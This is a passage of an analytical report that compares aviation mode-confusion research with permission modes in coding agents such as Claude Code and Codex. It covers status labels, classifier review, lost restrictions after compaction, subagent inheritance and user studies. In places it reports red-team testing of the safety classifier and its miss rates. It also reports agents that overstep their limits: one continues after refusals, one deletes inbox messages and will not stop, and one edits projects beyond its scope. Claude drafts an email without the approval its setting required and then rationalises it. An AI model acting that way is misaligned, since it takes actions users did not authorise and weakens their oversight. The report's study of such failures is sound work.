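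### Names based on effects

Designers could name modes after what happens to an action. For example, dontAsk could become "Refuse instead of asking", acceptEdits could become "Edit and delete files", and Codex's Ask for approval could become "Ask outside the workspace". The command Daniel Vaughan recommends in place of `--full-auto` already works this way. It sets the sandbox to `workspace-write` and approval to `never`, so a reader can tell that Codex may change files in the workspace and won't ask first.

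However, no short name can cover every exception, because a mode's effect also depends on the operator's rules, the sandbox and which files the agent tries to change. Renaming a mode can also break scripts and make older advice harder to follow. OpenAI may have thought each of Codex's successive names was clearer than the last, but a developer reading instructions from a few months earlier has to work out that the old names refer to the same settings.

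A mode's name should describe the effect that operators are most likely to rely on, and the display should mention an exception when it applies. In plan mode, that effect is blocking edits. The status bar could read "plan mode on, edits not blocked" in sessions where plan mode does not block edits, and stay unchanged in others. The extra zeros on the A320's display similarly made the size of the descent obvious without renaming either mode.

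Removing the exception would be better still. Claude Code already enforces plan mode's blocks in VS Code when bypassPermissions is available, so it could presumably do the same in the terminal. Blocking only the agent's editing tool would not be enough, because shell commands can also change files. Claude Code could send those commands to the classifier, as it normally does in plan mode when auto mode is available. Some operators would find this annoying, because they made bypassPermissions available to avoid such checks. But they could still switch from plan mode to bypassPermissions by pressing Shift+Tab once.

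## How the current mode is shown, and whether operators notice

A status bar that reads "plan mode on, edits not blocked" helps only a developer who looks at it and understands it. Three cases from earlier sections show how a display can fail to inform its operator. When Sarter and Woods's observer switched off the glideslope, the indicator vanished and no message replaced it. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the pilots could read the word "RETARD", but the same word also stood for a less dangerous mode. On Asiana flight 214, the display correctly showed "HOLD", but none of the three pilots noticed it.

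Designers need to add a mode indication where one is missing and reword it where it is ambiguous. Neither change would have helped the Asiana crew, whose display already showed the correct mode.

### Active and armed modes in the cockpit

Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, describes a generic main flight display with two lines of mode names. The first shows the active lateral and vertical modes in green, and the second shows any armed modes in white. A pilot waiting to join a course might see HDG in green with NAV in white below it. When the aircraft reaches the course, NAV replaces HDG on the green line.

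Pilots can easily miss a few letters changing colour, so manufacturers add a more noticeable cue. Boeing's display briefly puts a green box around a new mode. Guidance from the US regulator, the FAA, recommends a similar signal when an armed mode becomes active, such as boxing and flashing the text for about ten seconds. It also suggests a sound when the autopilot is working unusually hard, for example against ice on one wing, so the pilot can take over before the autopilot disconnects.

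These signals mark a change, so they can't help when an expected change fails to happen. In 1983, Soviet fighters shot down a Korean Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Aviation Today, a trade magazine, gives two possible explanations for why it strayed. The crew may never have selected the mode that would follow their route across the Pacific. Or they may have selected it and assumed it would take over as usual, although the aircraft never came within the required 7.5 miles of the route. In the second case, a box that marks mode changes would not have alerted them, because the mode never changed.

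A display can also make two armed modes look the same. In the flight guidance system that Miller and Potts analysed, the main display shows identical text whether the pilot has armed Navigation or Approach. Only the lamps beside the NAV and APPR buttons differ. Either mode can capture a course, but only Approach then arms the vertical mode that follows a glideslope down to the runway. A pilot who pressed NAV instead of APPR could therefore see the expected text and the expected turn, and discover the mistake only when the aircraft didn't start to descend.

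Miller and Potts suggest showing "GS", for glideslope, on the armed line whenever the lateral part of Approach is armed. The specification omits it because the vertical part does not arm until the lateral part has captured the course. Adding "GS" would remove the ambiguity, but the display would then show the vertical part as armed slightly before it is.

The lamps don't distinguish armed modes from active ones, so a pilot has to read them together with the text on another panel. In the talk *What's it doing now?*, Boeing human-factors researcher Mumaw (2000) gives the distance between the control panel and the mode display as one reason pilots monitor the automation poorly.

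Aircraft in service also have similar labels. According to Aviation Today, a NASA study of the MD-11 found that many annunciations looked alike even though the aircraft could then fly very different paths. The researchers counted 289 rules for moving between the aircraft's vertical modes, and the pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them.

### Twenty 747 pilots and an eye tracker

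Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) studied whether pilots look at the mode display and how they respond to what it shows. Twenty volunteers, all airline pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400, each flew a simulated one-hour trip while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

Mumaw had described the design in his talk, before anyone had analysed the data. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles with an experimenter as the other pilot, then took a test of how well they understood the automation.

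The researchers included events that a pilot monitoring the automation should have noticed. Air traffic control took the aircraft off its programmed route, so the pilot had to restore the navigation modes later. The simulator displayed three artificial mode changes at separate points, two for pitch and one for the autothrottle. Near the end, the glideslope and its indicator disappeared, as in Sarter and Woods's earlier experiment.

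In one event, the researchers put the aircraft into a cruise mode called VNAV ALT, which would keep it level when it reached the point where it was supposed to start descending. To descend on schedule, the pilot first had to get it into VNAV PTH. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, reports that four of the 20 pilots did so. Nine of the other 16 looked at the words "VNAV ALT" and took no action. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why it had stayed level.

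This result suggests that making labels more visible would not fully solve the problem. A flashing box might have helped the other seven, who apparently never looked at the label, but the nine who did look needed to know what VNAV ALT would do when they reached the descent point.

Over the whole flight, the pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude much more than the mode display. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed automatic mode changes. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens attributed these lapses partly to displays that show too little and partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding of complex modes.

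Eye tracking can't show what a pilot has taken in. Mumaw and Billman point out that someone can look at a display while listening to the radio or thinking about a holiday. People can also look straight at something unexpected and miss it. In a well-known experiment, almost half the viewers who were following one part of the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. So some of the nine pilots may have been surprised because they misunderstood VNAV ALT, and others because they didn't register the letters at all.

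The pilots may also have done worse than they would in service, where a second pilot might have caught the wrong mode. It was not the experimenter's job to do so. The artificial mode changes are also hard to interpret, because a pilot who ignored a false label and flew by the airspeed made no practical mistake.

But other evidence also suggests that pilots miss mode changes shown on their displays. Rosenkrans quotes a 2004 Boeing paper's claim that 30–40% of mode changes on Boeing's displays go undetected despite the green box, but he doesn't explain how Boeing measured this. He also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots still strayed significantly from their intended flight path.

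### Two symbols for six modes

Claude Code's terminal has far less to show than a 747. According to Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026, the status bar contains one symbol and a few words:

| Symbol | Text beside it |
|---|---|
| Pause | "manual mode on" or "plan mode on" |
| Double arrow, as on a fast-forward button | "accept edits on", "auto mode on", "don't ask on" or "bypass permissions on" |

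The text always identifies the mode, so the complete label is not ambiguous in the way that armed Navigation and Approach are, but the symbol alone is. A developer who sees only the double arrow could be in dontAsk, which refuses to run the date parser's test, or in bypassPermissions, which runs almost anything. Anthropic may have meant the symbols to show whether the session stops for the operator. That would explain the double arrow for dontAsk, which never waits for an answer, but acceptEdits has the same symbol and does stop before the test command.

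Even the full label can fail to show which permission rules are in force. In the earlier example, a terminal where bypassPermissions is available shows the same plan mode label whether or not plan mode's blocks apply. A pause in auto mode raises a similar problem, because Anthropic lists no label for it. If the bar still reads "auto mode on" while Claude Code is asking for approval, the label is wrong about how the next command will be handled. If it changes to "manual mode on", the developer has no warning that one approval will bring auto mode back.

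Operators can also miss a mode label that is correct. A developer who presses Shift+Tab once too often can switch Claude Code into auto mode without a confirmation prompt, and the only sign is the changed text in the status bar.

Claude Code shows a notice about auto mode the first time it starts a session in that mode by default. In the terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the session, with a link to the documentation. In VS Code, it is a card that stays on the new-conversation screen until the developer dismisses it. The terminal notice presumably scrolls out of sight as the agent works, and later sessions show only the mode label. Boeing's green box also disappears quickly, but it comes back at the next mode change.

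A developer who wrongly believes the session is in Manual may discover the mistake when the classifier blocks an action. Claude Code then shows a notification and adds the action to a list of recently blocked actions, where the developer can approve a retry. If nothing is blocked, the developer would have to notice that no prompts had appeared.

### Runs without a status bar

Some Claude Code runs have no status bar. When a script runs `claude -p`, the agent carries out one request without an interactive screen, so the operator has to infer the mode from the script, the settings and the results.

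Before version 2.1.302, a run with no mode specified could start in auto mode if it didn't fetch Anthropic's feature flags, the remote switches that turn parts of the program on or off. Turning off telemetry could prevent the fetch, so a developer trying to protect their privacy could have changed how the agent's actions were approved, with no label to show it. These runs now start in Manual, so after an update the same script might have actions refused that used to go to the classifier.

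Claude Code has a startup notice about the variable that turns off prompts before dangerous deletions. A program built on Claude Code's software kit may not display this notice, and Anthropic warns that a missing notice does not mean the prompts are still on.

The best fix for scripts is probably to set the mode in the command, where anyone who opens the script can read it. Claude Code could also print the mode and where that setting came from as the first line of every unattended run, which would at least leave a record for anyone who investigates later.

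As of May 2026, Snowflake's Cortex Code shows the mode beside a single chat, so a developer could read the mode correctly but misjudge where it applies.

### What the display should tell the operator

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots should be able to answer three questions at any time: what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing that, and what they planned for it to do next. These questions presuppose that the pilot chose the mode. A developer's mode may come from a built-in default, an administrator or a project file, so a coding agent's display also needs to show where the mode came from.

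This suggests four things a developer needs to know, which the cockpit and Claude Code cover unevenly:

| What the operator needs to know | Typical cockpit display | Claude Code's terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Which mode is active | Green text | Symbol and text |
| Why it is active | Usually not shown | A notice at the first automatic start in auto mode, and a message when an administrator turns auto mode off |
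| What will happen to the next action | Left to the pilot's knowledge of the mode | Left to the developer's knowledge of the mode, until a prompt appears |
| What would change the mode | The armed mode, but not the condition it is waiting for | Not in the status bar |

The best argument for the third row is that the pilots who read "VNAV ALT" and did nothing had the mode's name but needed to know what the mode would do. While the agent fixes the date parser, the status bar could show "auto mode (default): classifier checks commands". During a pause, it could show "auto mode paused after 3 blocks: approving this command resumes it", which covers all four rows in one line.

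Boeing has explored the same idea for aircraft. Rosenkrans describes a proposed flight guidance system with only seven modes. Its display would show what the aircraft is doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", so pilots would not have to memorise rules for each mode. Aviation Today adds that the control panel would have a field for previewing a new target. Neither article reports a trial showing that pilots made fewer mode errors with the system.

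A terminal window may be too narrow for a full explanation, and people tend to stop reading a long line that rarely changes. The display should probably always show the mode and its effect. It could show the reason for the mode when the mode changes, and the rest of the explanation on request.

### Whether a permanent label is enough

Claude Code's present label is arguably enough. An airliner may have about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes and display several at once, while Claude Code has six and shows one at a time. A developer also isn't flying an aircraft and can look at the status bar at any time.

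A developer who checks the mode label in the status bar before going to lunch will usually learn what they need to know, but the label doesn't prompt anyone to check it. Mumaw, Billman and Feary, in *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, argue that expectations determine what pilots look at. By the same reasoning, a developer who is sure the session is in Manual has no reason to look at the status bar.

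Telling people to be more careful is unlikely to fix this, because attention to a monitoring task can decline within 15 minutes. Mumaw and colleagues conclude that urging pilots to stay vigilant won't work. It isn't clear what routine to teach instead. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) found that people in aviation widely agree on the need for better monitoring, but that researchers still know little about what effective scanning looks like. Most programmers have never been asked to practise this kind of monitoring, which has been part of a pilot's job for decades.

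Developers also have fewer other ways to notice that they are in the wrong mode. A wrong autopilot mode eventually shows in the aircraft's speed and altitude, but a passing test looks the same in Manual and auto. The label may be a developer's only evidence of the mode, so it matters more than the cockpit's mode display, even if developers look at it less.

The cockpit studies show that trained people can miss a correct label that is always displayed, or read it without acting on it. There is no obvious reason why developers would do better, though the studies don't measure how many of them overlook the status bar.

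### Alerts, symbols and confirmations

The remedies below come from the cockpit or follow from how Claude Code works. Nobody appears to have tested them on people who use coding agents.

The most direct way to help operators notice a mode change is to alert them when it happens. Operators already approve many prompts by habit, so they might ignore alerts too, and the extra messages might make them read everything less carefully. To reduce that risk, alerts could be rare and appear without stopping the work or asking for an answer. Claude Code could leave out changes that the developer has just made with Shift+Tab, and highlight only those that nobody commanded or that remove a check, such as auto mode coming back after a pause.

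By Boeing's figure, pilots missed about a third of changes that had a box around them, so we shouldn't expect too much from such signals. It may help to put the signal where people are already looking. Pupil Labs' *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display facilitating pilots’ monitoring performance* describes an experiment in which green borders appeared around the airspeed, altitude or heading after an autopilot mode change. Pilots looked at the primary flight display more often, but more briefly each time. Pupil Labs makes the eye tracker used in the study. More frequent looks also don't prove better understanding, as the nine 747 pilots showed.

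A coding agent could apply the idea by marking each action in its transcript as "approved by you", "approved by classifier" or "not reviewed". A developer reading about the date parser's test would then notice in passing that they had not approved it. The label would appear too late for them to stop that command, but it might help them stop the next one.

Separate symbols would be easy to add. At a minimum, dontAsk and bypassPermissions should have different symbols, because they treat the same test command in opposite ways. A new symbol for bypassPermissions would also make an accidental switch easier to spot from across a desk. It would not help a developer who never looks at the bar, and users would have to learn what each symbol meant.

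A confirmation before the agent gets more autonomy would reach people who don't look at the status bar. Claude Code already warns about bypassPermissions and asks some users once whether to replace the starting mode in their settings with auto. Asking at every switch would be less effective, because people who always give the same answer soon press the key without reading the question.

A gentler option would be to copy the cockpit's armed modes. When a developer pressed Shift+Tab to select a mode with fewer checks, Claude Code could show the mode's name in white and activate it only when they sent their next message. Someone who had pressed the keys by accident would have time to notice, and someone passing through bypassPermissions on the way to auto mode would never activate it. A switch to a mode with more checks should still take effect at once, since a developer who switches to Manual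 while the agent is working probably wants to stop something.

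## Hazards that cockpit categories do not cover

Boxed labels and armed modes are cockpit conventions that suit coding agents because the hazards they address are much the same in both settings. Five features of coding agents are harder to match to cockpit categories: a classifier judges actions one at a time, operators type restrictions into the conversation, some modes consist partly of instructions to a model, one person may supervise many agents, and frequent updates change the rules.

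Leveson's six categories are so broad that one will fit almost anything, so a fit proves little. In the cockpit, a category is also useful because engineers can find the hazard by searching a design for the feature the category names, and the usual repair for that feature reduces the hazard. The category of uncommanded mode changes is useful in the same way for the pause after repeated classifier blocks. Anyone who searches the published rules for such changes will find the pause, and announcing it would help.

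The cockpit and the coding agent differ in degree, however greatly, if the search and the repair both work, but in kind if only the name fits. Pilots may still have met a hazard that the six categories leave out, such as the brittleness and literalism Billings described, so the comparison also has to consider what pilots already put up with.

### A reviewer whose decisions vary

In Manual mode, a developer who knows the mode can predict that running the date parser's test will bring up a prompt. In auto mode, they may also have to predict what the classifier will decide. Anthropic publishes what the classifier allows and blocks by default, but similar actions can get opposite answers. These examples are from late November 2026:

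| Action | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing to the main branch | An ordinary change | A change that would send secrets outside the repository when it runs |
| Amending the last commit (a saved set of changes) | Rewording the message of a commit the agent made in this session | Amending a commit the agent did not make in this session |
| Deleting jobs or stored data | Jobs the agent created in this session | A database that the agent did not create and the operator did not name |

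Some actions are on neither list. For example, if the agent tries to push the parser fix to a branch called `production` that isn't the repository's main branch, the classifier evaluates the push "on its own terms".

The decision also depends on what the developer said earlier, what the agent has done so far and whether the project contains uncommitted work. It may also depend on which model does the review. Claude Sonnet 5 normally handles the reviews that Claude Code requests itself, but operators have been able to choose another model since version 2.1.302. In many sessions, Anthropic's server does the review instead. The status bar shows "auto mode on" in all of these sessions.

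Pilots could reply that they have dealt with unpredictable automation for decades. At Bilbao, nobody could have worked out in the seconds before touchdown that the computers would override the sidesticks. The cockpit categories also fit some classifier behaviour. If the developer asked for an action, the classifier's refusal is an operator authority limit. When two similar pushes get different results, that looks like inconsistent behaviour.

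But Airbus had the computers' formula, so its engineers could find the term responsible and remove it. Claude Code can print the classifier's complete rules, but they are written in ordinary language and a model has to apply them. An engineer can read the rule against "irreversibly destroying files" and still not know whether the model will apply it to a particular command.

Testing is the main alternative, but it can only sample cases. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The overall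 miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary work. The 2% is more relevant to predictability because it shows that a change can improve decisions overall and still reverse some that were right.

A reviewer can be effective even when its decisions are hard to predict. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These were flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm, so the figures don't give the rate for all users.

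A pilot at Bilbao and a developer in auto mode can both know the mode and still be wrong about the result, so for the operator the two situations differ only in degree. Checking the design of auto mode is fundamentally different from checking a cockpit's, because there is no complete list of conditions to check.

### How a typed restriction can disappear

Suppose a developer in auto mode types, "Fix the date parser, but don't push until I've looked at it." The agent makes the fix and tries to push it to the main branch. The classifier would normally allow this, but it first rereads the conversation, finds the restriction and blocks the push. The block stays in place until the developer lifts it in a later message, even if the agent decides that the developer must have looked by now.

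The developer doesn't review the parser fix, and gives the agent several other jobs in the same session. When the conversation becomes too long, Claude Code replaces the earlier messages with a summary, a process called compaction. This can remove the message that contained the restriction. When the agent next tries to push, the classifier rereads the conversation, finds no restriction and allows the push. The developer's colleagues receive the unreviewed fix.

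A restriction stated in the conversation can be lost when the conversation is summarised, even though the developer never withdrew it and the status bar shows "auto mode on" throughout. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Code's VS Code extension began summarising very long conversations that the user had left idle on 30 October 2026. A developer could therefore go to lunch with "don't push" in the conversation and come back to a summary without it.

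Anthropic warns that compaction can remove a restriction but reports no case in which this led to an unwanted push. A good summary might well keep the restriction, and most sessions may never get long enough for compaction to matter.

A stored deny rule avoids the problem. If the developer adds `Bash(git push *)` to the deny list in a settings file, Claude Code checks each shell command against the rule before the classifier runs and refuses any command that matches. Compaction does not affect the rule because the rule is not part of the conversation.

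However, the rule can't include the sentence's condition, "until I've looked at it", so the developer has to remove the rule before the agent can push. The rule also matches the command as written, so a script that pushes in some other way could get past it. A rule that makes Claude Code show a prompt for each matching push, even in auto mode, is closer to what the developer meant.

A fairly close precedent in the cockpit is the A320's Open Descent mode, which does not apply altitude limits that the pilots have programmed. The crew at Bangalore entered this mode without realising it. A pilot who has entered a limit can go on believing that the aircraft will stay within it, just as a developer who has typed "don't push" can go on believing that the agent won't push.

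The altitude limit is a stored number, though, so a designer can list the modes that ignore it and display a warning in each. "Don't push" is a sentence in a conversation, so Claude Code has no stored item to display or report missing. To fix this, Claude Code could offer to save the restriction and keep it on the screen when the classifier first blocks an action because of something the developer said.

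The difference is therefore one of degree. An engineer looking for uncommanded changes in what the agent is allowed to do would find compaction. Better feedback would help once the software had information to display.

### Blocks and instructions in the same mode

In *Agent mode*, Pocock defines a mode as a permission setting bundled with instructions to the model. He argues that a block alone isn't enough, because the model will propose an edit, be blocked and try another way. In plan mode, the instructions direct the model towards reading, asking and proposing, while the software blocks edits in most sessions.

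The block works the same way however the model responds to the instructions, but behavior that depends only on the instructions can vary from one session to the next. For example, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, but the agent is still supposed to ask when the operator's request relies on the agent asking. Suppose a developer types, "Remove support for two-digit years, and ask me what to do with the old records." The agent might stop and ask in one session but decide in another that the answer is obvious and rewrite the records, even though the permission rules and the label on the screen are the same in both.

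A developer can easily mistake an instruction for an enforced block. Suppose they tell an agent in Claude Code's auto mode, "Don't push, and don't edit the file of test dates." A push goes to the classifier, which treats the developer's instruction as a reason to block it. But according to Anthropic, ordinary edits in the working folder skip the classifier, so the test dates are protected only if the agent follows the instruction. A deny rule for that file would block the agent's editing tools from changing it.

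How well a model follows a mode's instructions may depend on their wording and on what else the model has read. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) found that some of the reusable files people share for agents contain instructions to proceed without asking for approval. Neither Pocock nor Anthropic says how often models depart from a mode's instructions.

Arguably, none of these hazards is new. Turbulence or a faulty sensor can prevent Altitude Hold from holding the altitude while the label stays the same. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a wrong altimeter reading made the autothrottle stop controlling the speed. Flight crews also depend on instructions that people may not follow, such as a captain's request that the first officer call out the airspeed.

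The captain's request, however, is between two operators and isn't part of how the autopilot works. A system can monitor Altitude Hold by comparing the actual altitude with the selected one and sounding an alarm if they differ. No comparable measurement shows whether an agent should have asked about the old records, because that depends on how a reasonable person would read the request it was given.

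Designers can partly fix the problem by replacing instructions with enforced blocks, as the deny rule does for the test dates. They can't do this for "ask when you're unsure", because the software around the model can't detect when the model should be unsure. With such instructions, coding agents differ in kind from cockpits.

### Several agents under one operator

A coding agent can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of a job in separate conversations. Anthropic says that in an ordinary session these run in the background by default while the operator keeps working. The main agent decides when to delegate, so the operator doesn't have to ask for them. Soldani writes that Claude Code can delegate to up to a thousand copies of itself in one run, and that it can now do more than one person can supervise by attention alone.

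An operator can define a subagent in a file and give it a permission mode there. If the file doesn't set a mode, the subagent takes the main session's mode. If it does, the result depends on the mode of the main session:

| Main session's mode | What happens to the subagent's own setting |
|---|---|
| auto, acceptEdits or bypassPermissions | Claude Code ignores it and uses the main session's mode |
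| plan | The subagent stays in plan mode, but a setting of dontAsk makes Claude Code refuse actions instead of asking |
| Manual or dontAsk | Claude Code uses it, unless it is bypassPermissions, or auto when auto mode is unavailable |

Suppose a team creates a subagent to review code and sets it to plan mode, so it will comment on the date parser without changing it. A developer tries the reviewer from a session in Manual mode, and it doesn't edit any files. The next day the developer's session is in auto mode, so the reviewer is too. It can now edit the parser without a permission prompt, even though its definition file still sets the mode to `plan`.

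Ignoring the setting is useful when the file specifies fewer checks than the main session has, because a subagent set to bypassPermissions could otherwise escape the classifier. But the same rule also discards settings that require more checks. A team that wants a reviewer subagent to leave files alone should remove the subagent's editing tools and shell access, since those limits don't depend on the mode.

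In auto mode, the classifier reviews a subagent's task before the subagent starts. It reviews individual actions by the same rules as in the main session, then reviews the work and the final report at the end. If it finds a problem in that last review, the main agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top.

When a background subagent needs the operator's approval, the prompt appears in the main session with the subagent's name. If the operator chooses an answer that lasts for the session, it also applies to the main agent. An operator who means to let only a reviewer subagent run a certain command may therefore let the main agent run it too.

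Several permission prompts can also arrive at once. According to Anthropic, Claude Code began showing a count, such as "2 of 5", on 30 September 2026. In October it began showing the oldest prompt first, so that a new prompt would no longer cover the one the developer was reading. Before that change, a developer could have read one request and approved another.

Pilots already supervise several automated systems that affect one another. On flight 1951, the crew had to understand how the autopilot and the autothrottle would interact when each relied on a different altimeter. The problems with subagents also fit the existing categories. The reviewer's setting is an ignored input, and the answer that applies to the whole session has an unintended side effect.

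The usual fixes would work here too. Claude Code's list of running tasks already shows which model each subagent uses, and it could show the permission mode as well. In auto mode, the rule simplifies supervision, because a developer who knows the main session's mode also knows its subagents' mode.

An airliner has a fixed set of systems that its pilots have studied, while a coding agent adds subagents as it works. This difference is large, but it is one of degree. With a thousand subagents, a complete list would be unreadable, so the display would have to pick out exceptions, such as subagents whose own permission setting Claude Code has ignored.

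### Defaults that change between releases

Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview. It became the default starting mode on some plans on 14 August. Version 2.1.283 made it the default on every plan in late September, about six months after the preview.

For a developer on an Enterprise plan who had never chosen a starting mode, sessions started in Manual before that update and in auto after it. The developer had done nothing differently, and each version followed its own documentation. Anthropic had said in August that the change was coming and promised to notify Enterprise administrators, and Claude Code shows its own notice. A developer who missed both could keep waiting for prompts that no longer came.

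From 29 September, some unattended runs also started in auto mode, until version 2.1.302 reversed the change. Someone who learned the rule in early October would then have been wrong again.

The pace of change makes it hard to keep up by reading. Soldani checked his handbook against version 2.1.241 on 23 August and version 2.1.322 on 12 November, so the version number rose by an average of one a day. In that time Anthropic added 41 pages to the documentation and removed 29, leaving 203.

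Aircraft software changes too. Only some of Boeing's 737s received its altimeter comparison, and later A320s display descent rate differently from the A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. A pilot who moved between older and newer aircraft could carry the wrong expectation from one to the other, much as the Enterprise developer did from one day to the next.

An aircraft manufacturer needs a regulator's approval to make a significant change to an autopilot, and pilots must train on a type of aircraft before flying passengers in it. Claude Code changes so quickly that a course as long as Air Inter's A320 training would be out of date before many students finished it. The Strasbourg and Amsterdam accidents suggest that certification doesn't guarantee that pilots understand an autopilot, but it gives airlines time to tell them about a change.

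An engineer who applies the six categories to only one version can miss this hazard. Starting in auto mode when the operator hasn't chosen a mode is a clear rule, and it isn't an indirect mode change. Comparing two versions shows that the same action, starting a session, now has a different result. That is inconsistent behaviour, and listing the differences before each release would find it. The hazard therefore differs from aviation's only in degree, although releases come too quickly for aviation's usual remedy of training everyone first.

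Developers who choose Manual in their personal settings are normally protected from a new default, but not from new exceptions. On 9 November, Anthropic changed how Claude Code treats mods, which are add-ons whose code runs inside the program. Actions that a mod takes by itself no longer bring up a prompt, even if the operator has a rule to ask first. Rules that refuse an action still apply. A developer's "ask" rule would look the same in the settings file but cover less than it had the week before. After an update like this, Claude Code could check the operator's saved rules and list any that now cover less.

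## What is known about confusion among coding-agent operators

Most of the hazards described so far are inferred from documentation, which can show how a developer might misjudge a permission mode but not whether any developer has. Cockpit researchers tested whether pilots misjudged their automation by putting them in simulators and asking what it would do next. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study of people using coding agents, so the evidence has to come from studies designed to measure other things.

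### What would count as evidence

To show that an operator experienced mode confusion, we need to know what they believed about the mode, what the mode actually was or did, and what they expected or did because of that belief.

A harmful action in a permissive mode is a case of mode confusion only if the operator was mistaken about which mode was active. Suppose an agent deletes a database while Claude Code is in bypassPermissions. The developer may have thought the session was in Manual and expected a prompt first, or may have known that nothing would stop the agent and taken the risk. The log would look the same in both cases. Coding agents destroyed data in several incidents in 2025, but the records rarely show which mode the operator believed was active.

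Knowing what an operator wanted doesn't establish what they expected the software to do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. She had typed an instruction rather than chosen a mode, and we don't know whether she thought the software would enforce it.

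A bug report could meet the standard if the user says which mode they thought was active and attaches a log showing the actual one. Maintainers can then confirm what the program did, but not what the user believed. One good report would show that a particular confusion happens, but even many reports wouldn't show how often, because people who never notice a mistake don't report it. The OpenAI forum thread described earlier doesn't meet the standard because it shows users who were unsure which setting they needed, not users who were wrong about which one was active.

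### What practitioners say about their agents

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Twelve of the interviewees used Claude Code and four used Codex. The survey asked about permission requests in detail:

| What respondents said | Share | Number asked |
|---|---|---|
| They fully understand how the agent behaves | 73.0% | 115 |
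| They doubt actions that agents claim to be taking | 62.6% | 115 |
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% | 107 |
| They skim permission requests | 33.6% | 107 |
| They have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% | 107 |
| They approve requests by default | 20.6% | 107 |

The first two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 41 people claimed full understanding and also doubted what agents told them. These answers may be consistent, since some respondents may have meant that they understand the agent's output, which they can check. One interviewee who used Claude Code made this distinction, saying that they understood only "observable things" and not what happened internally. Almost half the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, a far larger share than in the survey.

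Although 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. 33.6% said they had become less careful, but Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher because respondents were describing their own habits.

The survey did not test whether respondents knew which mode their agent was in. A developer could sincerely claim full understanding and still mistake an auto mode session for a Manual one. Two design choices also made the survey less likely to find such people. Respondents who had never noticed an agent asking for permission skipped the permission questions, which reduced the number asked from 115 to 107. Some of those eight may have turned prompts off deliberately, but someone who didn't know their agent was in a permissive mode could give the same answer. The researchers also dropped a question about unexpected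 agent behaviour after a trial with three PhD students, because the fixed answers seemed too restrictive.

The respondents were unpaid volunteers recruited through industry contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and other social networks, and more than half worked in Sweden or Brazil. People with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part. The survey can't show whether users of one product are more confused than users of another. The interviews ended in August, the month auto mode became Claude Code's default on some plans, so they could reveal little about that change.

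### The developer whose agent stopped asking

One interview comes close to the evidence we need. A developer using Codex to debug a program understood that its mode required their approval, and they turned down several of its requests. Eventually the requests stopped but Codex kept working, and the developer felt it had got around the refusals.

We know roughly what this developer believed, and that they were surprised. We don't know which mode Codex was in or what it did after the requests stopped. At least four explanations fit:

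- Codex switched to actions that its mode allows without approval, such as editing files in the workspace. The developer knew the mode but misunderstood what it covered.
- The developer had answered an earlier prompt in a way that approved similar actions for the rest of the session.
- The mode had changed, and the developer had lost track of it.
- The agent found a way past a block that should have stopped it.

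The first three would be mode confusion, or close to it, while the fourth would be a security failure that the developer had understood correctly. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent that continues after a refusal may have found another way to do the job without bypassing anything. A record of the session's settings and commands could have shown which of the four happened.

Two other interviewees described agents that did more than they expected. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. The other gave an agent full permission and found extra files and an edited README. Both misjudged what the agent would do with its access, but they seem to have known how much access they had given, so these are automation surprises without any clear sign of mode confusion.

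### An approval setting that did not always ask

By contrast, Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, recorded settings and behaviour but studied no users. They reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial products: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Only Codex is mainly a coding agent. In late May and early June 2026, they set up each product from scratch, granted it a few permissions if it offered any, and gave it tasks under each available setting. They then revoked the permissions and checked whether the product had lost them.

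The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, although drafts were set to "Needs approval", and the request was marked in the browser's log as needing no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

When Michael and Roesner asked Claude why it hadn't prompted them for permission, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the log is good evidence that the setting didn't always lead to a prompt. The researchers conclude that a model was sometimes reviewing actions without telling the user. The only other settings were to always allow the action or to block it, so a user couldn't choose to be prompted every time.

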